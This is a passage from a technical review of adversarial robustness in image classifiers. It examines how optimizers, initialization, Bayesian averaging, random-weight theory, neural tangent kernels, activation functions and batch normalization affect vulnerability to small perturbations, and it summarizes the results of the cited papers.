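*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) − ReLU(*w*<sub>2</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>2</sub>).

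The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Once the exponential loss is low enough that the network classifies both examples correctly, gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent both converge to this boundary. In this case the KKT conditions favor robustness.

The speed depends on how the weights and biases grow. Each neuron soon becomes active on only one of the two examples, and the boundary is then at

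*x*\* = (*b*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and biases. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps *t*, because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For almost all starting points with a low enough loss, the distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(*t*).

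If the biases start at zero, as is common, the boundary starts in the best position. Training first moves it away and then very slowly brings it back. For example, with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2.5, *w*<sub>2</sub> = −0.5 and a step size of 0.05, the boundary is, by the formula, still about 0.08 from its best position after a million steps. Getting within 0.01 would take more than 10<sup>40</sup> steps. In 10,000 simulated runs with random initial weights, 2,368 reached a low loss, and about a tenth of those had a numerator at least as large as in this example.

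Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they prove the slow rate only for two neurons and two examples. The network in the example also loses little robustness. After a million steps, its margin is 8% below the best possible, whereas the averaging network with 100 clusters withstands perturbations only about a seventh as large as the best classifier can. The slow rate may not apply to Min and Vidal's pReLU network, because their proof uses the squared loss, with which the weights settle at a finite size. Their proof also guarantees near-optimal robustness after a limited training time.

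## Changing the optimizer while the data stay fixed

Min and Vidal trained both a robust network and a fragile one on the same clusters by changing only how the weights encode the classifier, which changed the path of gradient descent. In a deep network, researchers can change that path by swapping the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. If the learning algorithm causes adversarial vulnerability, swapping the optimizer could change robustness even if the images and architecture stay the same.

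### SGD against adaptive methods

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, measured on a small batch of examples. Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradient has been, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones.

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that on one artificial problem, the SGD solution resists both l2 and l-infinity attacks better than the adaptive solution. This gave an early reason to expect the choice of optimizer to affect robustness. But earlier work designed the problem to make adaptive methods less accurate on new data, so the result does not separate robustness from accuracy.

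Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared the optimizers on seven image datasets where the resulting networks had similar accuracy. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, for the five color datasets. They trained every network for 200 passes through the data, without weight decay or batch normalization, and chose the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy. The table gives accuracy under l-infinity attacks generated with Croce and Hein's method, averaged over three training runs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

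| Dataset | Budget | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 53.9% | 50.6% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | None | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 17.0% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| Imagenette | None | 89.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Imagenette | 2/255 | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
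| MNIST | None | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 87.5% | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 31.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10, SGD led by about seven points at 2/255, but at 4/255 all three networks failed on more than 99% of images. Ma and colleagues did not test the usual budget of 8/255, where accuracy could only have been lower. On MNIST, SGD led by 23 points at 0.1, the budget Yang and colleagues used for that dataset.

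SGD had the highest robust accuracy in nearly every comparison, but the two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp, sometimes differed from each other much more than SGD differed from the better of them. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, robust accuracy at 1/255 was 48.3% with SGD, 45.5% with Adam and 14.8% with RMSProp.

Adding momentum to SGD changed little. Batch normalization widened SGD's lead over Adam on CIFAR-10 to 11 points at 1/255, but it also made all the networks more fragile. At 2/255, the SGD network with batch normalization had 9.1% accuracy, less than the Adam network without it. SGD also led on a set of spoken commands, with 36.7% accuracy against Adam's 29.2% at an l-infinity budget of 0.0005. A test on a vision transformer is less informative, because Ma and colleagues retrained only its final layers and because every version had about 1% accuracy at 1/255.

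### Frequencies that the task does not need

Ma and colleagues trace the difference to the frequencies in an image. A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine checkerboards. Natural images have most of their energy in the broad patterns. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the patterns from the training images, either the weakest or the finest, and call the removed patterns irrelevant frequencies. Networks trained on these altered images were nearly as accurate on unaltered test images as networks trained on the originals.

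They then added random noise to test images, one band of frequencies at a time. Noise in the lowest of ten bands hurt all the networks about equally. Noise in the higher bands had little effect on SGD networks but often a large one on Adam and RMSProp networks, especially in the middle and upper bands of CIFAR-100.

A linear model shows how an optimizer could cause this. The model predicts a number *y* from an input *x* as ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, and training minimizes the squared error, ½(⟨*w*, *x*⟩ − *y*)². The inner product stays the same if both *w* and *x* are rewritten as frequencies. If some frequency never occurs in the data, its weight has no effect on ordinary predictions, so any value fits equally well. An attacker, however, can add that frequency to the input. For weights that fit the data exactly, the worst perturbation of l2 length ε points along *w* and raises the loss from zero to

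ε² ‖*w*‖² / 2.

Every unnecessary weight therefore makes the model more fragile.

At each step, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in the weight of frequency *i* by 1 − ησ<sub>i</sub>², where σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of that frequency in the data. If the variance is zero, the weight keeps its random starting value. Ma and colleagues compare this with sign gradient descent, a simplified form of Adam and RMSProp that moves every weight by η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

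They worked through a case with three pixels. The three frequencies are the average brightness, the difference between the left and right pixels, and the difference between the middle pixel and the outer two. In that order, their variances are 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, their correct weights are 5, 10 and 0, and their starting weights are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. The learning rate is 0.01.

For about the first 110 steps, sign descent raises the weights of all three pixels equally, which changes only the weight for average brightness. The gradient at the right pixel then changes sign, so each step becomes +0.01, +0.01 and −0.01. That pattern mixes all three frequencies, so it changes the third frequency's weight by about 0.008 per step. About 530 steps later, the brightness weight is correct and the third frequency's weight stops changing at about −4.3. It is never corrected because the third frequency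 doesn't occur in the data and so contributes nothing to the gradient.

Gradient descent ends with a squared weight length of 125, and sign descent with about 143. Both models fit the data almost perfectly, but sign descent has about 15% higher loss under attack.

This mechanism depends on both the data and the optimizer. If the third frequency varied in the data, sign descent would correct its weight. If the optimizer took signs frequency by frequency instead of pixel by pixel, the gradient for the third frequency would be zero and its weight would never change. Gradient descent would also produce a fragile model if there were many irrelevant frequencies and the initial weights were large, as in Suggala and colleagues' example.

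The evidence that this model applies to photographs is weaker. Removing fine detail from the training images shows that a network can do without it, but the detail could still carry information about the label. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* found that networks can classify over half of ImageNet pictures from fine detail alone. Adam may therefore be learning fragile patterns that do predict the label, which would fit the claim that vulnerability comes from the data.

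Ma and colleagues also computed an upper limit on each network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. The limit was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, but its size predicts robustness poorly. On CIFAR-100, the limit was only 4% higher for Adam than for SGD, yet Adam's accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of perturbation, was ten percentage points lower.

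### When Adam learns the better features

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) seems to favor Adam. It studies two-layer ReLU networks on data with one cluster in the negative class and two in the positive class. In one setting, the negative center is at (−0.375, 0) and the positive centers are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Gradient descent uses only the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary at zero. Sign descent also uses the second coordinate, and its boundary bends toward the Bayes-optimal one.

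Vasudeva and colleagues did not attack these networks, but the geometry implies that the one trained with sign descent is more robust. The straight boundary from gradient descent is 0.225 from the positive centers. The bent boundary from sign descent, which they write as 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + |*x*<sub>2</sub>| = 0, is about 0.31 from the positive centers and 0.36 from the negative center. An attacker starting from the center closest to the boundary would thus need an l2 perturbation more than a third longer against sign descent than against gradient descent.

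The experiment on real images tested changes in the data distribution. Two-layer networks learned to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, using images with a colored patch in the corner that also indicated the class. When the patch colors were swapped at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD, because the SGD network relied more on the patch. Changing the patch color is a large change to a few pixels, so this test provides little evidence about small perturbations spread over the whole image.

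The two papers do not conflict, and the same property of adaptive methods can explain both results. These methods take sizable steps in directions where plain gradient descent takes small ones or none. A model trained with Adam benefits when such a direction contains a useful and fairly robust feature, but becomes sensitive in ways an attacker can exploit when the direction contains nothing or only a fragile pattern. The papers would conflict only if either one ranked the optimizers for all data, and Vasudeva and colleagues explicitly decline to do so.

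For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent has an advantage over Adam against l2 attacks because it tends toward the widest l2 gap between the classes. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a result that Adam instead converges to the solution that minimizes the largest weight, which can leave a narrower l2 gap.

### Training long after the data are fitted

If gradient descent tends toward a large margin, training for longer might improve robustness. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The normalized margin is the network's smallest output in favor of a correct label, divided by a power of the length of the weight vector so that enlarging the weights alone does not raise it.

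They tested this on MNIST with a four-layer convolutional network trained by SGD. The gradient almost vanishes once the network fits the data, so they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Between the 38th and 10,000th passes through the data, the training loss fell from about 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−882</sup>, and the normalized margin grew about 21-fold. Accuracy on unperturbed test images fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

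Lyu and Li measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack. On test images, the networks had almost the same robust accuracy for perturbations below about 0.2. For larger perturbations, robust accuracy rose with training up to 935 passes, but the remaining 9,000 or so added little or nothing. Robustness grew more slowly than the margin. Lyu and Li suggest this may be because the network's sensitivity to its input also changed during training. They repeated the margin measurements on CIFAR-10 but did not measure robustness there.

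Longer training can help only to the extent that the limit it approaches is robust. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, that limit is not robust. In the two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the limit is robust, but the boundary approaches it only at a rate of 1/ln(*t*). When some examples are mislabeled, longer training can destroy robustness, as it did for Nakkiran's black and white squares.

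The experiments on optimizers and long training give little evidence about the separate effects of learning rate and batch size. Ma and colleagues chose a different learning rate for each optimizer, such as 0.2 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam on CIFAR-10. Lyu and Li kept the batch size at 100 and tried several constant learning rates, but they compared only the margin, which grew similarly at each rate.

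### Initial weights

The size of the initial weights can determine whether a two-layer network learns a robust solution or a fragile one. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied how initialization affects robustness in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker can change a node's description or add and remove links, so the attack budgets are not comparable with those for images.

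For attacks on node descriptions, they prove that the expected change in the output is at most proportional to

ε · ∏ ( 2<sup>t</sup> ‖*W*<sub>0</sub>‖ + 2<sup>t+1</sup> ‖*W*<sub>\*</sub>‖ ),

where the product runs over the layers, *W*<sub>0</sub> is a layer's initial weight matrix, *W*<sub>\*</sub> the solution that training approaches, and *t* the number of training passes. Smaller initial weights and shorter training both lower this limit. In experiments on two kinds of graph network, GCN and GIN, the choice of initialization made a difference of up to 50% in performance under attack.

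The experiments are better evidence than the formula. After 100 passes, 2<sup>t</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, so the limit is far too high to describe a real network. Ennadir and colleagues give a tighter version that grows slowly when the learning rate is small. But a rising upper limit does not prove that robustness falls, so the formula does not contradict Lyu and Li's gains from longer training. Ennadir and colleagues extend the formula to deep networks in general, but the measured gap of up to 50% is for graph networks.

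### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. It approximately solves

min over *w* of E[ max over ‖*v*‖ ≤ ρ of L(*w* + *v*, *x*, *y*) ],

where *v* is a change to the weights *w* and ρ limits its size. Adversarial training has the same form but perturbs the image instead. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that SAM made networks more robust than standard training did, without lowering their accuracy on unperturbed images.

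*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* re-examined this gain in 2026 with its ensemble score, which separates bugs specific to one network from patterns that similar networks share. The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and with SAM at ρ = 0.3, each attacked with 100 steps of targeted PGD.

| l-infinity budget | Robust accuracy, SGD | Robust accuracy, SAM | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, SGD | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, SAM |
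|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At 1/255, low-scoring examples fell from roughly a fifth of all test images to about a twentieth, enough to account for the whole gain in robust accuracy. SAM thus protects mainly against adversarial bugs. Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss around these bugs forms a narrow, steep pit, while the loss around other adversarial examples curves about as gently as around ordinary images.

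An earlier explanation held that SAM, like adversarial training, leads networks to learn more robust features. To test it, Crawford and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled a network when the attack followed the gradients of the whole ensemble and so had to alter features the networks shared. They found that the features learned with SAM were almost as fragile as those learned with SGD. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 length of the perturbation was 0.38 for both SGD and SAM, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. On SVHN, it was 0.65 for SGD, 0.59 for SAM and 1.03 for adversarial training.

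### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces one set of weights with a probability distribution over many sets and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. If vulnerability came mostly from the quirks of individual networks, averaging might remove it. Several groups reported that it did, and their reports were supported by a theoretical argument that the gradients available to an attacker vanish in the limit of infinite data.

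Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, inspected the published code and found mistakes in the attacks. One evaluation averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of following the gradient of the averaged prediction. Very large outputs made many gradients round to zero, the same failure that Croce and Hein found in ordinary networks. The code also applied softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities, twice.

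Correcting these errors lowered accuracy on MNIST under 40 steps of PGD from a reported 97% to 2.19% for networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method available. For an approximation that needs less compute, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked them at the usual l-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On MNIST at 0.3, a small convolutional network kept 0.6% accuracy when trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.1% with ordinary training. Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference on Fashion-MNIST or at smaller budgets.

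The lack of a gain at small budgets is surprising if many weak attacks exploit bugs that other networks do not share. There may be no gain because an attacker who targets the average can look for new perturbations that work on it, instead of reusing those made for a single network.

### Muon under adversarial training

The optimizer also affects adversarial training, where the loss already rewards robustness. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) compared SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, with Muon. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and replaces each update with an approximately orthogonal matrix, so the update has about the same strength in every direction instead of being dominated by a few.

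The table gives their results for a PreActResNet-18 adversarially trained and attacked on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set.

| Optimizer | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Ordinary accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.6% | 45.8% | 82.4% | 41.7% |
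| AdamW | 65.2% | 39.6% | 69.2% | 38.6% |
| Muon | 78.0% | 43.9% | 85.7% | 43.7% |

Muon lost almost no robust accuracy by the end of training, while SGD lost four points. AdamW was less accurate on both unperturbed and adversarial images, so its lower robustness may simply reflect poorer training. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adaptive methods matched SGD on unperturbed images.

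Yan and colleagues report that Muon matched or beat SGD on larger convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, but SGD did better on vision transformers and ImageNet. They prove that Muon with weight decay λ keeps the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix below about 1/λ, unless it started higher. They set λ to 0.0005, which allows a factor of 2,000 per layer, so the guarantee is too weak to explain the measured robustness.

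### How much of the gap optimizers have closed

The ResNet-50 experiments of Crawford and colleagues allow a direct comparison between SAM and adversarial training on the same images. At 3/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 7.5%, while adversarial training reached 83.2%, so SAM closed about 5% of the gap. At 8/255, adversarial training reached 61.6%, and SAM closed none of the gap. SGD's advantage over Adam on CIFAR-10 had also nearly disappeared by 4/255, and Bayesian averaging gave no clear benefit at 8/255.

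Accuracies near zero could hide some progress, since a network that still fails at 8/255 may take a larger perturbation to fool than before. The size of the smallest change that altered shared features would reveal such progress. Measured in l-infinity, it averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) for both SGD and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarial training.

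## Changing the architecture while the data stay fixed

Unlike the optimizer, which adjusts a network's weights during training, the architecture determines what those weights compute. It consists of the number and width of the layers, the connections between them, the activation function and any normalization. All of these are in place before training begins, so researchers can measure how vulnerable a network is while its weights are still random.

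### Fragility before training

Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, where *w* points in a random direction in *d* dimensions. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed input, so the inner product is typically only about ‖*w*‖‖*x*‖/√*d*. Moving the input straight along *w* changes the inner product by ‖*w*‖ per unit of length. The sign therefore flips after a distance of about

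(‖*w*‖‖*x*‖ / √*d*) / ‖*w*‖ = ‖*x*‖ / √*d*.

For a CIFAR-10 image with every value at one half, ‖*x*‖ is about 28 and √*d* is about 55, so the distance ‖*x*‖/√*d* is about 0.5, which happens to be the usual l2 budget. By the same reasoning, an l-infinity change of about 3/255 is enough. A perturbation in a random direction would have to be about as long as the image vector.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that ReLU networks with random weights behave the same way if each layer is much narrower than the one before. For an input *x* of dimension *d* and length √*d*, the output is at most about √(ln *d*), and the gradient has at least a constant length everywhere within a distance of order √(ln *d*) from *x*. Following the gradient therefore brings the output to zero after a move of about ‖*x*‖/√*d*, up to a logarithmic factor.

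The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, even one for which a robust classifier exists, so the data cannot be the cause of a random network's vulnerability. The bounds of Fawzi and colleagues, by contrast, apply to every classifier because of how the inputs are distributed.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) drop the condition that layers get narrower, and allow a large range of widths at fixed depth. Each ReLU unit has a kink where it switches on, but they show that the gradient of the whole network barely changes over the distance of an adversarial perturbation. The network is nearly linear over that distance, so the calculation for a random linear classifier still applies.

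The constants in the theorem grow exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently deep random network computes almost the same value for every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is also useless as a classifier.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function. They prove only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work. They also describe an exception: if each neuron stays off until its input exceeds 1, and the image is scaled down so far that no neuron's input comes near 1, a small perturbation doesn't change the output. The biases of −2 in Frei and colleagues' robust network protect it in a similar way.

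De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* that the nearest adversarial example for a very wide random network is at least about ‖*x*‖/√*d* away, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any mix of convolutions, pooling and skip connections, but the guaranteed distance depends on the architecture. It is proportional to the square root of the share of pixel positions that remain when the network flattens its feature maps into a list. Shrinking a 32-by-32 image to 4 by 4 before flattening makes the guaranteed distance eight times smaller, although this does not prove that the network is more fragile.

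### What random weights leave unexplained

These theorems cover most settings of the weights, but training selects unusual ones, since a network with random weights classifies no better than guessing. Adversarial training also produces networks with the same architectures that withstand much larger perturbations, so these architectures are not inevitably fragile.

Random weights cannot explain transfer either. Two random linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, so a perturbation that flips one shifts the other's output by only about 1/55 of the amount needed to flip it. Yet about half of Nakkiran's ordinary adversarial examples also fooled a separately trained network. Something in training must align the networks' gradients, either the shared images or the shared way of fitting them.

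Two sets of measurements connect the theory to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using MNIST images rescaled to length 28. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, while the formula gives a distance of 1. De Palma and colleagues compared the distances to adversarial examples in random and trained networks. The distances were very similar on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 training shortened them by a factor of about three.

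If the architecture alone set the distance, training would have had little effect on either dataset. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of the two datasets. The random-network calculation is best read as a baseline that networks do not exceed after standard training, and that they fall below on the more difficult images.

### Features that belong to a kernel

A network that is wide enough to analyze exactly shows how architecture and data combine. When such a network trains with a very small learning rate, each weight moves so little that the output is a linear function of the weights throughout. The neural tangent kernel then describes everything about the training. For two inputs, it is

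Θ(*x*, *x*′) = ⟨∇<sub>w</sub> *f*(*x*), ∇<sub>w</sub> *f*(*x*′)⟩,

which measures how far a training step on *x*′ alters the output on *x*. In the limit of infinite width, this kernel depends on the architecture but not on the data, and it stays constant during training.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the kernel to write down adversarial examples without training a network. With training images *X*, labels *Y* and learning rate η, the average output after time *t* is

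*f*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) = Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)<sup>−1</sup> (*I* − e<sup>−ηtΘ(*X*, *X*)</sup>) *Y*.

Differentiating this with respect to *x* gives the direction of attack. The resulting perturbations also fooled real two-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, as long as the networks were very wide and their learning rate was small. The attacker needs the training set and the architecture, but not the trained weights.

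The same formula splits the classifier into features. The matrix Θ(*X*, *X*) has eigenvectors *v*<sub>i</sub> with eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, and the output becomes

*f*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) = Σ (1 − e<sup>−ηλ<sub>i</sub>t</sup>) φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*), with φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = ⟨*v*<sub>i</sub>, *Y*⟩ ⟨Θ(*x*, *X*), *v*<sub>i</sub>⟩ / λ<sub>i</sub>.

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each φ<sub>i</sub> as a feature. They call a feature useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the more common class, and they call a useful feature non-robust if an attack reduces its accuracy to zero or close to it. Ilyas and colleagues instead defined both properties by correlation with the label.

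Features with large eigenvalues tended to be the robust ones. The simplest case, a linear classifier, suggests why. Its kernel is the ordinary inner product, and if the images are centered at zero, its features are the principal directions that Goh examined. Images vary a lot along a direction with a large eigenvalue, which by Goh's formula makes that feature harder to attack. Because of the exponential factor, gradient descent also learns the features with large eigenvalues first. Training for longer adds features with small eigenvalues, which raise accuracy and lower robustness.

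In this account, features depend on both the data and the architecture, because the eigenvectors that define them are computed from the training images *X* and the kernel Θ, which describes how the architecture compares those images. The kernel identifies the particular functions that a given learner uses, which partly answers Nakkiran's objection that every dataset with a useful robust feature trivially has non-robust ones too.

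In practice, the architecture made less difference than the formula allows. Tsilivis and Kempe compared seven kernels on CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes and found that the features were "surprisingly consistent across architectures". This favors the claim that vulnerability comes from the data, although all seven kernels describe networks trained by gradient descent. Richardson and Weiss's support vector machine, which used a different kind of kernel, was much more robust than a convolutional network on the same synthetic faces.

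Keeping only the robust features of a standard kernel did not give a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the kernel of ordinary finite networks, which changes during training, and found that it changed much faster under adversarial training. The kernel gained new features and gave more weight to robust features. The analysis of very wide networks uses a fixed kernel, so it leaves out the process that makes real networks robust.

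### Architectures that compute the same functions

Changing a network's architecture usually changes both the set of classifiers that training can reach and which of them it tends to find. Researchers can separate these effects by using linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. Each network therefore still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with overall weights *w*.

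Vardi summarizes which solutions gradient flow tends toward when the classes are separable. A fully connected linear network of any depth tends toward the *w* with the smallest l2 norm that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. A two-layer diagonal network, in which each layer only rescales the individual inputs, tends instead toward the smallest l1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which favors solutions that use few inputs. Convolutional linear networks tend toward solutions that use few frequencies.

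These preferences affect robustness because an example's l2 distance to a linear classifier's boundary is the output divided by the l2 norm of *w*, while its l-infinity distance is the output divided by the l1 norm. Suppose every example is *y* times the same vector, a 1 followed by a hundred 0.1s.

| Linear network | Preferred weights | l2 distance to boundary | l-infinity distance to boundary |
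|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Proportional to the inputs | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Diagonal, two layers | Only the first input | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The data and the available classifiers are the same in both rows. Switching to the diagonal network raises l-infinity robustness more than fivefold but reduces l2 robustness by almost a third, so which architecture is more robust depends on the norm.

The result describes the end of very long training. Vardi cites work showing that a diagonal network with large initial weights behaves like the fully connected one if training stops at a fixed loss. The theory of implicit bias is much less developed for residual networks, which CIFAR-10 experiments usually use.

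### Activation functions

Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU made an otherwise fragile two-layer network robust under standard training on clustered data. The most detailed recent comparison of deep architectures used adversarial training, so it doesn't show how architecture affects robustness under standard training.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends. One of their three families is Swish,

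σ(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e<sup>−α*x*</sup>),

which is a smooth version of ReLU. Its second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals α/2, so a larger α gives a sharper bend. The other families bend by α/4 and α. Plotted against α, the robust accuracies of the three families differed, but plotted against the maximum second derivative they nearly coincided up to about 15. The best results came when this maximum was between 4 and 10. The same range was best for two network sizes, three kinds of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

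The table gives results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Activation function | Maximum second derivative | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.36 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.50 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.00 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
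| Swish, α = 14 | 7.00 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The two Swish rows are the cleanest comparison because only α differs between them, and their robustness differs by almost seven points. The second derivative explains the other rows poorly. ELU bends more sharply than GELU, Swish with α = 1 and Mish, but it is the least robust of all. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

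They argue that a weakly bent activation leaves the network too close to linear, while a sharply bent one makes the loss change steeply as the weights change. To check this, they measured the curvature of the loss, which was indeed lowest when the maximum was between 4 and 10. But they measured curvature on networks with standard training and robust accuracy on networks with adversarial training. They do not report how robust the standard networks were, so their results don't show whether a better activation function would protect a network that never trains on attacked images.

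### Batch normalization and very long training

Batch normalization has a clearer effect under standard training. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding it to a network trained with SGD reduced robustness to perturbations of size 2/255 more than switching to Adam did.

Batch normalization may also block a gain in robustness that appears late in training. Humayun and others found that networks can become more robust long after their test accuracy has leveled off, but that batch normalization undoes this delayed robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, therefore left it out of their ResNet-18. They kept layer normalization, a related method, in their transformers, where it did not prevent the effect.

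Fahradyan and colleagues link the late gain to massive activations, a handful of hidden values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. A neuron with weights *w* and bias *b* switches on or off where ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ + *b* = 0, and an input *x* to its layer lies

|⟨*w*, *x*⟩ + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

from that boundary. If one entry of *x* is huge and *w* does not cancel it, the distance is large. They prove that a large enough activation can push the boundaries of all neurons away from an image, and that the network is then exactly linear in a ball around it.

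Bartlett and colleagues prove that random networks are fragile because they are nearly linear around each input. For a linear function to be robust, its slope must also be small relative to its output, which the theorem on massive activations does not guarantee.

A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 kept 39.8% of its predictions under attack. Setting its four largest activations to zero reduced this to 21.9%, while doing the same to four random activations reduced it only to 38.8%. But removing the largest activations also cut accuracy on unattacked images from 71.9% to 59.4%, so the network may have become easier to fool because it was damaged.

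Massive activations and late robustness appeared together in fully connected networks, a ResNet-18, vision transformers and language models, which suggests that the effect depends more on training length than on the type of network. The effect is also small, since the attacks on CIFAR-10 had a radius of 0.0025, which is less than a twelfth of the usual l-infinity budget and a two-hundredth of the usual l2 budget.

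These experiments also don't establish whether convolutional networks or transformers are more robust, because Fahradyan and colleagues trained the two with different learning rates and batch sizes. Such details can matter as much as the architecture, as random flips and crops did in Li and colleagues' test of the robust dataset.

### Architecture against training method

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared the effects of architecture and training method. They used two residual networks of very different size, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, each in a version with standard training on CIFAR-10 and a version with adversarial training at an l2 budget of 0.5. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification, then for the shortest one at right angles to it,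 and so on for 50 directions.

With standard training, the two architectures had almost the same distances to the decision boundary. With adversarial training, the larger network had greater distances, though it also differed in its training settings. In both cases, the gap between architectures was much smaller than the gap between standard and adversarial training. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 along the first direction.

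| l2 size of perturbation | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The standard network's median distance is only slightly above 0.1. The formula for a random linear classifier gives a median of about 0.34 on images of this size, so the trained network is roughly three times as fragile. The comparison is crude, but it agrees with the factor De Palma and colleagues measured.

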